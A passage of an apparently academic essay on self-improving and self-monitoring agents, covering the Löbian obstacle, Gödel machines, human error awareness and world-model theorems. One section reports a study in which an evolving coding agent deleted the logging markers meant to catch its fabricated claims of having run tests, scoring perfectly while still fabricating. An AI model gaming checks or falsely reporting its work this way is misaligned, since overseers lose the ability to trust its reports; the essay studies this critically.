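An agent could instead refuse to rely on a later self unless it can prove that the later self's reasoning is sound. Fallenstein and Soares studied an agent with a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only with a proof that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. The component might suggest replacing the agent's program with a slightly faster one of the same design. The new program would also act only on proofs, so the agent could approve it if it could prove that whatever the new program proves is true.

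If both programs use the same formal system, Löb's theorem rules this out. A system that could prove its own proofs reliable in this way could also prove that every possible action, even a disastrous one, is at least as good as the default. A sound system can't do that, so the agent rejects the faster program, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*. Rejecting a harmless improvement is self-defeating too. The obstacle does have one benefit in the button case, where an agent that can't prove that its later self will press the button has to press it now.

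Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, each successor uses a weaker proof system, which its predecessor's system can prove sound. An agent that starts at level seven can justify only seven rewrites this way. The second uses an infinite sequence of systems. An agent using one system can trust proofs in the next, but only proofs that some check holds at every step. It could accept its successor's proof that the floor never floods, but not a proof that somebody will eventually press the button, which is the kind of proof the paradox depends on accepting. Claims about total discounted reward can also take the permitted form, because rewards far enough in the future hardly change the total.

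Related limits apply to an agent's knowledge of itself. According to *Self-referential theories* (2020), an idealised machine that knows only truths, can do arithmetic and can reflect on itself can't know both that it is truthful and exactly what its program is, though it can know that it is truthful and has some program. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in philosophy and game theory, become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

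The *Gödel machine*, which Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003), is the best-known design for an agent that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs, using axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, surroundings and utility function. It can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, once it proves that making the change now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the option of making any change it might find later, so Schmidhuber concludes that any change it makes is the best available. The machine also judges a proposed new utility function by its present one, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents do.

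Schmidhuber calls the machine "conscious" or "self-aware" in the sense that it can inspect and modify all of its behaviour. That ability would make its self-model about as reflective as a self-model can be, but it does not show whether the machine experiences anything.

The conclusion about optimal changes assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it therefore can't approve a successor that uses the same axioms. It also has trouble showing that any change is better than staying unchanged. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the machine can't rule out that it would happen to find the best possible policy without the change.

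Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, but thinks humans can do little better in such cases. This seems wrong, because engineers often try out changes and adopt them without proof.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The system started with one coding agent built around a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, the system selected an agent from an archive. That agent read the logs of its own test performance, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. The resulting agent took a coding test and joined the archive if it worked and could still edit code.

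The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. In a separate run on another benchmark, Polyglot, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, so its improvements carried over to a different test.

Testing caught changes that left an agent unable to edit code, and the archive limited the damage from other harmful changes. In a comparison run without an archive, the system always built on the latest working agent, and a bad change made later improvements harder because it had damaged the ability the agent needed to repair itself. With the archive, the system could return to an earlier version. It could also keep building on a change that looked harmful at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, and a rule of accepting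 only immediate gains would have eliminated them.

The tests also overstated the best agent's performance. It scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agent with the highest score on a small sample has usually been a little lucky.

A more serious failure occurred when Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce *hallucinated tool use*, in which the language model writes that it ran tests and they passed, although it ran nothing. The researchers' program marked real tool use in the logs and checked whether the model was imitating the markers. After only two modifications, one agent achieved the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, but it still hallucinated. The best agent that the researchers judged honest scored 1.67. They had hidden the scoring code from the agents,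 and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

The cheating was self-defeating if the agent's goal was to become a better programmer, because it removed evidence of the agent's errors from the logs that guide the next change. If the goal was a high score, the agent succeeded, like the robot that earns a point for each puddle.

The agents could edit their own code but not the rules for testing and selecting agents, so the judgement that a change had done harm came from outside them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by a measure of whole lineages instead of single agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another, Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. The earlier agent's deletion of the markers suggests that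 giving agents more control over how they change is risky, because they may also gain control over the evidence that a change was bad.

### Which failures need perfect logic

The Löbian obstacle applies only to agents that require proof. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares thought self-improving systems would probably use formal logic whenever they needed great confidence in their successors' code. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a system can improve itself without formal proofs, though it accepts some bad changes. An agent that judges its successor informally can still pass on its own blind spots, but this doesn't follow from Löb's theorem.

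The spurious proof also requires an agent that knows its whole program and searches for proofs long enough. Demski and Garrabrant think agents that can't work out every consequence of what they know may still face a version of the problem. One likely version is a false belief about an action the agent never takes and so never tests. The robot that always went out at nine came to hold such a belief without proving anything.

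The procrastination paradox doesn't depend on proof. A probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle has almost the same problem. The paradox requires an endless future in which delay does no harm. A robot with a 1% chance of breaking down each day would have a reason to press the button today. Real agents that put things off for ever are more likely to resemble the naive person.

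### Selves that distrust each other

An agent's successive selves can distrust each other even if the agent doesn't use proofs or face an endless future. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a 2026 essay, treats the agent at each moment as a separate player in a game. In one example, Dean thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done over the week if he went to bed early, but he doesn't believe that tomorrow's Dean would use the rest to work hard, so he stays up working tonight. Charlie also stays up working, but for a different reason. She stayed up last night, got little done today, and would feel guilty about resting. Both keep up a record of hard work but achieve less than they could.

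The essay calls an agent *locally rational* if each of its selves does the best it can, given what it believes the later ones will do. Suppose the floor-cleaning robot can earn 2 points a day by cleaning carefully, 1 by cleaning quickly and 0 by staying in its dock, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each day, the robot expects its later selves to keep cleaning quickly unless it breaks that routine, in which case it expects them to stay in the dock for good. Cleaning quickly is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, and cleaning carefully is worth only the 2 points it earns that day. So the robot cleans quickly every day, although cleaning carefully every day would be worth 20.

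All the robot's selves want the same thing and discount at a constant rate, so they don't have the conflict of preferences that traps sophisticated people. Their predictions about the quick routine come true every day. A deadline wouldn't help much. The robot can safely clean carefully on the last day, but on the day before, careful cleaning is worth 2 points and is followed by a day in the dock, while keeping to the routine is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the robot keeps to the routine.

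The expected punishment is the weak point because, if one day's robot cleaned carefully, the next day's robot would gain nothing by staying in its dock and could earn 2 points by cleaning carefully too. The essay acknowledges that such threats may not be credible and that its formal agent is "obtusely dumb". It suggests that an agent would carry out the threat only if deep distrust of its later selves were part of its identity.

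The essay also conjectures that a different identity could solve the problem. A recovering alcoholic may stay sober without calculating how one drink would affect her later choices, because drinking would conflict with who she now is. If all her selves respect that identity, they can rely on each other. But Charlie and Dean show that an identity can also sustain a bad habit. The robot has a simpler option if it can survive a bad result, which is to clean carefully once and see whether it goes out the next day.

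## Detecting one's own errors with and without consciousness

A robot that cleans carefully once to see whether it still goes out the next day learns something only if it checks the result. Psychologists call such checking *performance monitoring*. An agent compares what its actions achieved with what it meant them to achieve, and treats a mismatch as a sign of error. The action might be a single keystroke or a morning's work. People are often conscious of their mistakes, but that doesn't show that they need consciousness to detect them.

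### Monitors that know very little

In 1986, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described an imaginary mind with two parts. The "A-brain" senses the world and acts on it, while the "B-brain" senses and acts on only the A-brain. The B-brain doesn't have to understand what the A-brain is doing. It could have a rule to make the A-brain stop and try something else if the A-brain keeps repeating itself, and the same rule would work for mopping and for chess.

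Repetition alone is a poor sign of trouble, because a robot that mops the same corridor every morning may be doing its job well. The monitor also needs a measure of progress and an expectation of how much progress is normal. Suppose each pass dries a wet patch four times in five. The chance that a patch is still wet after five passes is then 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. A patch that is still wet by then is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong, and a monitor that counts passes can detect this even if it has no information about water or tanks.

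Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis built expectations of this kind into a design that they called the *metacognitive loop* in 2005. It has three steps:

1. *Note* that something has violated an expectation.
2. *Assess* what kind of problem it is and how serious.
3. *Guide* the rest of the system towards a response, such as trying again, relearning or asking for help.

They and their colleagues tested this on Q-learning programs in a small grid world with two rewards. Once the programs had learned where to go, the researchers swapped the rewards. A monitor tracked the amount and frequency of reward. If either fell too far below the expected level, the monitor made the program discard its table and start again. Programs with the monitor coped better with a large change than programs that kept correcting their old tables. The monitor did not represent the grid or the reason for the shortfall.

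A monitor could help the leaking floor-cleaning robot in the same way, but its success depends largely on the third step. Suppose the monitor detects that the floor is wetter than expected. If its only remedy is more mopping, the robot will leak more. If it instead keeps the robot in its dock for a morning, the floor dries, and the robot gets the comparison that its log of puddles lacked. The monitor doesn't need to identify the robot as the cause, as long as it changes the robot's behavior enough to reveal the robot's effect on the floor. A monitor could also have helped Alan Winfield's rescuer robot, which kept switching between the two stand-ins, by counting its changes of direction and making it stick with one stand-in after the third.

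Such a monitor is a self-model because it represents how well the agent is performing. It isn't reflective, though, because it has no access to the agent's reasoning and doesn't assess the agent's goals.

### The wasp that repeated itself

Philosophers and AI researchers often cite digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* as animals without such a monitor. A female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out and drags it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. According to the story, an experimenter once did this forty times and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines. Dennett used the story for thirty years, and Millikan took it to suggest that the wasp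 doesn't understand the purpose of her actions.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions, but he also reported that wasps in another colony of the same species dragged their crickets straight in after a few attempts. He treated these wasps as exceptions, which suited his belief that God had fixed each species' instincts. In 1931 a popular science book retold the forty repetitions and, in the same paragraph, described an American wasp that had changed her behaviour. The engineer Dean Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from this book in 1963, but he left out the American wasp and Fabre's name. Hofstadter and Dennett quoted Wooldridge.

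Later tests gave mixed results too. The American wasp, which George and Elizabeth Peckham studied around 1900, repeated her visit four times on each of two days and seven times on another before taking the prey straight in. Wasps of one related species repeated it up to twenty times, while those of another stopped after three or four. In the largest test that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

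Even the twelve persistent wasps may not have been defeating their own goal. Their routine fails mainly when someone keeps moving the cricket. Some digger wasps use the visit to turn round so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Another inspection could also be worthwhile because parasites are common. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again was almost certainly useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in carelessly.

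The ten wasps that broke out don't show that wasps monitor their own progress either, because the urge to go inside might weaken with each visit. One could test this by arranging for a wasp to fail in a different way each time, so that repetition didn't weaken her urge to do any one action. A wasp that still changed her approach would be responding to the lack of progress. One wasp that Keijzer describes may have come close to this test. She had dug her burrow on a steep slope, and six times her caterpillar slid away before she could turn and grab it. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, pulled it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned. This is a single observation, but she didn't behave like an animal with one fixed routine.

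### Mistakes that people correct without noticing

Researchers can ask people whether they noticed a mistake and record their brain activity to see whether the brain registered it. Electrodes on the scalp usually pick up two signals after an error. The first, the *error-related negativity*, peaks within about a tenth of a second. A common explanation is that this signal comes from the brain comparing the efference copy of the command it sent with the command the task required. The second, the *error positivity*, begins roughly a fifth of a second after the error.

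Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, recorded both signals in 15 students over 800 trials each. In each trial, a circle flashed on one side of a screen, and the student had to look at the opposite side. Sudden flashes attract the eyes, so the students often glanced at the circle first. A second after the circle appeared, they could press a key to report having done this.

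The students looked the wrong way in 18.6% of the analysed trials and failed to report 60% of these errors. Yet they corrected about 97% of all errors by looking back the other way. They took 200 milliseconds on average to correct an unreported error and 314 milliseconds to correct a reported one. The early signal was about the same size in both cases, but the later signal was much smaller after unreported errors.

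The students also slowed down on the next trial, but only after errors they had reported. A correct eye movement normally took them 323 milliseconds, compared with 349 after a reported error and 321 after an unreported one. They could correct a mistake without noticing it, but then did not become more careful.

People may fail to notice their errors partly because they correct them quickly. In another experiment of this kind, reported in *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* (2012), people corrected 93.1% of the errors they didn't notice and 63.5% of those they did. The eyes have to end up in the same place either way, so a wrong glance that someone corrects at once leaves little to notice. The pattern was similar for much smaller mistakes. In *Becoming aware of subliminal responses*, Ficarella, Rochet and Burle recorded activity in the muscles people used to respond,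 and found that the wrong muscle sometimes began to contract, but too weakly to count as a response. People corrected all of these partial errors efficiently but were poor at noticing them.

It is harder to show that the people were completely unaware. The students in the eye-movement study gave their reports about a second late, so they might have noticed an error briefly and then forgotten it. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (2020) points out that asking people to press a key only when they notice an error discourages them from reporting errors they are unsure about. Researchers may then count half-noticed errors as unnoticed. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, re-examined the claim that the early signal is equally large with and without awareness. According to *Editorial for E-Book*, which introduces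 a collection of papers on error awareness, they found that the signal's size varies with awareness, and connected this with how people report errors and how confident they are.

Half-noticed errors could explain why an early signal appears at all on supposedly unnoticed trials, but they are less likely to explain why it is as large as on noticed ones. If three in ten unreported errors were half-noticed and only those produced the signal, the average signal across unreported errors would be about three tenths of its normal size. But a sample of 15 students is small enough to hide a moderate difference, so the finding that the signals are equal in size is less certain than it sounds.

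*A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (2020) offers another defence of unconscious detection. A stronger early signal may make a person more likely to become aware of an error. If so, the signal would be larger on average for noticed errors even though it began without awareness. This is plausible, so a difference in size doesn't refute unconscious detection. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a mixture of noticed and half-noticed errors could produce the same measurements.

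### Detecting an error without knowing the right answer

A person can miss her own error because she doesn't register what she did, as with the wrong glances, or because she knows what she did but not what she should have done. Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues tested a case of the second kind.

*Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection* (Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which people saw a digit for 16 milliseconds and had to decide quickly whether it was larger or smaller than 5. A ring of letters appeared around the digit's position 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit, and the sooner it appeared, the harder the digit was to see. After responding, people reported whether they had seen the digit and whether they thought they had made a mistake. The analysis of each experiment included 13 people.

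The early signal appeared only when people said they had seen the digit. This was true even when the letters always followed after 50 milliseconds and people saw the digit on only some trials, so the digit being easier to see can't be the whole explanation. This result is compatible with the one for eye movements, though they seem opposite. A student who didn't notice she had looked the wrong way still knew where she was supposed to look, so her brain had both commands to compare, whereas someone who hadn't seen the digit didn't know which key was right.

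People still judged better than chance whether they had been right on unseen trials. They did so even in the first experiment, where they were under strong time pressure and pressed the right key on only half of those trials, no better than guessing. One possible explanation is that information about the digit kept accumulating after the key press. Charles and colleagues propose that people evaluate themselves in two ways, through a conscious process that gives a definite verdict on a particular response and an unconscious estimate of how likely they are to be right.

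People may have glimpsed the digit in some of the trials counted as "unseen". When no digit appeared, they said that they had seen one only 3% or 4% of the time, so they were reluctant to claim a glimpse. In the trials with the shortest delay, they could not tell at all whether a digit was present. On those trials, their judgements of their own errors were slightly better than chance by one measure in the first experiment, but the second experiment gave no clear sign that they were better than chance.

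In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) showed people a row of seven letters and asked them to press one of three keys according to the middle letter. They had to ignore the six surrounding letters, which were identical to one another and always belonged to a different key. In a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. Participants then couldn't know the right key, but pressing the key for the surrounding letters was always a mistake, as the researchers had told them.

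The 21 people in the main analysis reported 81.6% of these mistakes, about the same share as when they could see the middle letter. When they pressed one of the other two keys, they correctly said they were unsure 93% of the time. The later brain signal followed the reported mistakes, but the researchers found no early signal.

| Error | What the person could know | Early signal | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
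| Glance towards the circle that went unreported | The right direction | About as large as for reported errors | None |
| Wrong key for an unseen digit | Which key she pressed | Not detected | Better than guessing |
| Key for the surrounding letters when there was no middle letter | Which key she pressed, and that it was wrong | Not detected | 81.6% reported |

The evidence that the early signal was absent is not conclusive. On these mistakes, the early signal did not differ from correct trials with a short delay before the pattern covered the middle letter, but it did differ from correct trials with a longer delay. Dumsky and colleagues attribute that difference to the correct trials themselves. The statistical test comparing the early and late signals across all the conditions also narrowly missed the usual threshold. The main analysis leaves out 12 of the 33 participants, who reported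 fewer than 40% of these mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence of what people can do than of what they usually do.

The behavioural results are clearer. The people who pressed the key for the surrounding letters knew that one of the other keys would have been better, but not which one. An agent can therefore recognise that it has harmed its goal before it knows what it should have done.

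These people relied on a rule that the experimenters had given them, which suggests that awareness of an error can draw on many kinds of evidence. Steinhauser and Yeung (2012), in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, treat this awareness as a decision in which evidence of an error builds up until it reaches a criterion, and the person can then report the error. On this account, the later signal reflects the accumulated evidence, which would explain why the signal is usually small after unreported errors. Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011), in *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, found no later signal at all after unnoticed errors in a fast button-pressing task.

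### Knowing that one did it

The eye-movement studies show, at most, that people can detect and repair very simple mistakes unconsciously. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* (2022) makes this point and turns to typing, which takes years of practice and involves language. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had already found something similar in skilled typists in 2010. While the typists copied words, a computer corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted others into words they had typed correctly. The typists tended to take credit for the corrected words and blame themselves for the inserted mistakes. But their typing slowed after their real mistakes, including those the computer had corrected, and not after the inserted ones.

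A typist might be conscious of an error when her finger slips, then conclude that she made none because the screen shows the correct word. Typists also slowed down after errors they did not report, but the students making eye movements did not slow down after theirs. This may be because a typist's next keystroke follows at once and uses the same movements, whereas the students had to wait for another circle.

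After a stroke that paralyses one side of the body, some patients insist that they can still move the paralysed arm, a condition called *anosognosia for hemiplegia*. In 2010, Gianna Cocchini and colleagues reported how patients paralysed on one side approach tasks that people usually do with two hands but can do differently with one, such as lifting a tray by supporting it in the middle. Some patients who denied their paralysis still used the one-handed approach. Others admitted that they were paralysed but acted as if they could use both hands.

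The first group seems to have taken the paralysis into account without being able to say "my arm doesn't move". But they might instead have learned the one-handed method by trial and error since the stroke, because trays held at the edge tip over. They would still be adjusting to their own limits, but their brains wouldn't need to represent the paralysis. A better test would be to watch how they approach a task they haven't tried since the stroke.

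These cases suggest that detecting an error, being conscious of the harm and attributing it to oneself are separate abilities. The students detected wrong glances that they were apparently not conscious of. Perry was conscious of the sugar on the supermarket floor but didn't attribute it to himself. The players who kept losing points to pirates were conscious of the attacks, but most didn't know which of their clicks brought the ships. The typists attributed a computer's mistakes to themselves. Becoming more conscious of the harm would not have corrected Perry, the players or the typists, because they didn't know where it came from.

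### What theories of consciousness imply

Some psychologists have equated consciousness with the ability to think about one's own mental states. On this view, as Charles and colleagues describe it, any information that a person can use in thinking about her own thinking is conscious by definition. If so, an agent could not evaluate its own performance unconsciously, so noticing self-inflicted harm by checking one's own work would always be conscious. The above-chance judgements about unseen digits count against this view, if people really hadn't seen the digits.

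In his more careful *higher-order theory*, the philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious if the person represents herself as being in that state, and that this representation can itself be unconscious. A person can judge "that was probably wrong" without representing herself as seeing a 4, so her judgement can be right more often than chance even when she doesn't consciously see the digit. On Rosenthal's theory, an agent can also detect that its action has harmed its goal without being conscious of the harm. To be conscious of noticing the harm, the agent would have to represent itself as noticing it, and so would need a self-model that includes some of its mental states. The theory gives no strong reason to think that this would help the agent choose better.

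*Global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, gives consciousness a larger role. In this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, including memory, planning and speech. If an error stays unconscious, only the systems already connected to the detector can respond. The theory therefore predicts that people can make familiar repairs to harm they don't consciously notice, but can't use the detector's information to form a new plan. A robot would be similarly limited if its leak alarm could switch off the pump but couldn't send information to its planner.

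The unnoticed glances fit this prediction, since the students repaired them but didn't slow down afterwards. The typists' slower keystrokes fit it too, because a connection within the typing system might be enough to produce them. Slowing is therefore a weak test, since the prediction fits both results. A better test would be to ask people to do something unfamiliar after each error, such as pressing a key with the other hand. But the students reported their errors by pressing a key, and the researchers counted an error as unnoticed when a student didn't press it. Because the researchers defined awareness as the ability to report an error, their experiment can't show that people need awareness to report one.

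In 2017, Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider proposed that the word "consciousness" covers two abilities. One is *global availability*, as in the workspace theory. The other is *self-monitoring*, which includes knowing how confident to be and whether one has made a mistake. They argued that either can occur without the other. As an example of self-monitoring without global availability, they cited typists who slow down after errors they haven't noticed. In a February lecture, Dehaene (2026) still listed error detection among the processes that can run unconsciously.

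This division helps explain what goes wrong in particular cases. If the robot's planner, navigation and reporting systems can all read its puddle count, the count is globally available. But the robot may still have no estimate of how often its leak sensor misses a drip, and then it will trust the sensor too much. Or a robot could keep an accurate record of its sensor's failures in a part of its memory that the planner never reads. The robot needs both abilities to use that record when deciding whether to have its tank mended. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider thought that a machine with both would behave as though it were conscious. Many philosophers would say it might still experience nothing, but the robot's decision about the tank doesn't depend on who is right.

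### Animals that decline a hard test

Psychologists have looked for self-monitoring in animals by letting them skip difficult questions. A monkey might learn to press one of two buttons depending on whether a pattern on a screen is dense or sparse. A right answer earns food and a wrong one brings a long wait. A third button lets the monkey move on with neither the food nor the wait. Monkeys use it mostly for patterns near the boundary between dense and sparse, where they would often be wrong, so they seem to know when they are likely to make a mistake.

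The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the monkeys need to know only about the pattern. A pattern near the boundary gives a monkey similarly weak tendencies to judge it dense and to judge it sparse. If the monkey dislikes the wait, it isn't much drawn to either button, so it presses the third. Its uncertainty affects what it does, but the monkey doesn't represent that it is uncertain. Carruthers therefore doubts that such tests show metacognition.

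Joëlle Proust, also a philosopher, accepts that they do, but denies that metacognition requires an animal to represent itself or its mental states. On her view, an animal can feel that a task is going well or badly from cues such as how quickly and smoothly it is reaching a decision. The feeling guides the animal to persist or give up. The animal doesn't have to think "I am unsure", just as a person can feel that she is about to remember a name without having a theory of memory.

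Part of this disagreement is about what "metacognition" means, but an experiment could provide relevant evidence. If an animal's choices depend only on the pattern, it should skip equally often on two patterns that it gets right equally often. If they also depend on how smoothly its decision is going, it should skip more often when something such as a noise disturbs the decision without changing the pattern, even if the noise doesn't make the animal less accurate.

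Both philosophers accept that an animal can avoid an action likely to harm its goal without having a concept of itself. Such an animal should have trouble, though, when the evidence of its errors comes from outside. Suppose a monkey watches a recording of a monkey that keeps choosing "dense" for sparse patterns and has to wait after each mistake. If the monkey is watching itself, it could learn from the recording to skip those patterns. But the feelings Proust describes accompany the monkey's own decisions as it makes them, so they would not help it recognize whose mistakes it was watching.

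## Whether general intelligence brings a self-model with it

A person would probably recognise her own mistakes in a recording, whereas a monkey might not. This could be because people are more intelligent. If so, any sufficiently capable agent might develop a model of itself, even if nobody built one in, and so see when its actions were harming its goals. Two mathematical results seem to support this idea because both conclude that a successful agent must have a model, but that model may not be of the agent itself.

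### The good regulator theorem

A *regulator* keeps outcomes steady in spite of disturbances, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator whose response r, together with an event s in the rest of the system, determines an outcome. They measure success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which is high when outcomes vary a lot and zero when the outcome is always the same. Their proof has four steps:

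1. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes.
2. It could lower the entropy by using one of these responses more often and the other less often.
3. So if a regulator has the lowest possible entropy, all its responses to a given event lead to the same outcome.
4. Keeping only one response for each event gives a simpler regulator that does just as well. Its response depends only on the event, so r = h(s) for some rule h.

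Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system. By this standard, the floor-cleaning robot is a model of the floor if it follows the rule "mop if there is a wet patch, otherwise wait". They concede that regulators that aren't models can do equally well, but call them "unnecessarily complex". The theorem is therefore weaker than the paper's title. Critics have also pointed out that the rule could prescribe the same response to every event, in which case it would contain no information about the system.

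Entropy also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. If the floor is dry one day in four, the entropy is about 0.81 bits. A robot that leaks so badly that the floor is wet every day reduces the entropy to zero, so by this measure it is a perfect regulator. Even when a regulator works well, the rule h describes only the rest of the system.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. In their version, an observer decides which combined states of the agent and its environment count as good. If the agent can keep the combined state good indefinitely from some starting point, the observer can always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it acts and receives information.

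Suppose the robot is driving back to its dock and has to arrive before its battery runs out. With twelve minutes of charge left, it will succeed if the dock is at most twelve minutes away, so an observer can interpret it as believing that. A minute later, with eleven minutes of charge left, the attributed belief is that the dock is at most eleven minutes away. This belief is about the dock, even though the robot is regulating its own battery. Virgo and colleagues conclude more generally that a system that regulates itself well has a model of its environment.

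The model can also be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, so the theorem allows an observer to credit it with a belief about the door. But a doorstop has only one internal state, so that belief can never change. Virgo and colleagues stress that such beliefs depend partly on the observer, who chooses what to treat as the agent and what to count as its goal. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent has any use for a model, or that it has a model of itself.

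### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) requires much more of the agent. The agent can be given many different goals, each made up of steps such as "reach the lift, then reach the kitchen". The number of steps is the goal's *depth*, n. The agent counts as general if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

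The theorem makes several further assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The effects of actions don't change over time, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it never chooses at random. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Someone who sets the agent goals and watches its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ such that

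|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose a robot has a 70% chance of leaving a puddle when it drives down a corridor, and an engineer wants to find out what the robot thinks that chance is.

1. She gives the robot a choice of two ways to succeed. It can turn left now and then leave puddles on at most k of its next 100 drives, or turn right now and then leave puddles on more than k of them.
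2. The turn doesn't affect the puddles, so it shows only which result the robot expects.
3. If k is 50, a competent robot turns right, because it will almost certainly leave more than 50 puddles. If k is 90, it turns left.
4. The engineer tries every value of k. An optimal robot first turns left at k = 70, so she estimates the probability as 70/100.

A less competent robot might switch a little too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ.

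Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state, though random choices make the estimates less accurate. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices were optimal.

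### Where the agent is in the model

The engineer recovers a list of what each action does in each state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise includes the consequences of actions, along with the structure of environments and how they change, among the things a world model may represent. The agent appears in these descriptions mainly as the source of the actions.

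The states could include the robot's body, such as the crack in its tank. A robot that can achieve a wide range of goals must then have learned that driving with a cracked tank wets the floor. This is the action-outcome contingency that the leaking robot's log of puddles lacked. General competence therefore brings some knowledge of self-inflicted harm, though that knowledge may be only implicit in the robot's choices. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses its model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

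The theorem also allows the agent to be ignorant of rare harms. If the tank bursts on one drive in a hundred, the error at depth 51 can be as large as two percentage points, so the robot could treat bursts as impossible. And the theorem doesn't apply to any world where irreversible harm is possible, because it assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and a robot that has destroyed its electronics can't return to a working state.

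The recovered model also doesn't include the agent's policy. It could correctly predict that leaving the dock at nine will wet the floor without predicting that the robot will leave the dock at nine. But an agent this competent seldom needs to predict its later choices separately. They will be close to the best available, so a planner that assumes it will choose well is nearly right. The theorem's competence requirement therefore reduces the need for this part of a self-model and gives no reason to expect the agent to have it.

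By contrast, Demski and Garrabrant say that an embedded agent can think about itself because it is made of the same pieces as its environment. That ability depends on the agent being part of its environment, not only on how well it achieves its goals.

The students who kept losing points to pirates were generally intelligent in the ordinary sense, but that didn't make them competent at the game, so they are not a counterexample to the theorem.

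An agent can also know what an action does without knowing how. Suppose that whenever the robot drives, the tray under its tank and the floor get wet at the same moment. The robot could achieve many goals in one unchanging building without knowing whether the water reaches the floor through the tray. It would need to know this to predict what would happen if somebody replaced the tray with a deeper one. In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model.

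### Harming a goal and doubting it

Another argument is that general intelligence requires a reflective self-model because it includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. This seems to conflict with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any *final goal*, a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Müller and Cannon (2021) reply in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the thesis is true only of *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of achieving a given goal.

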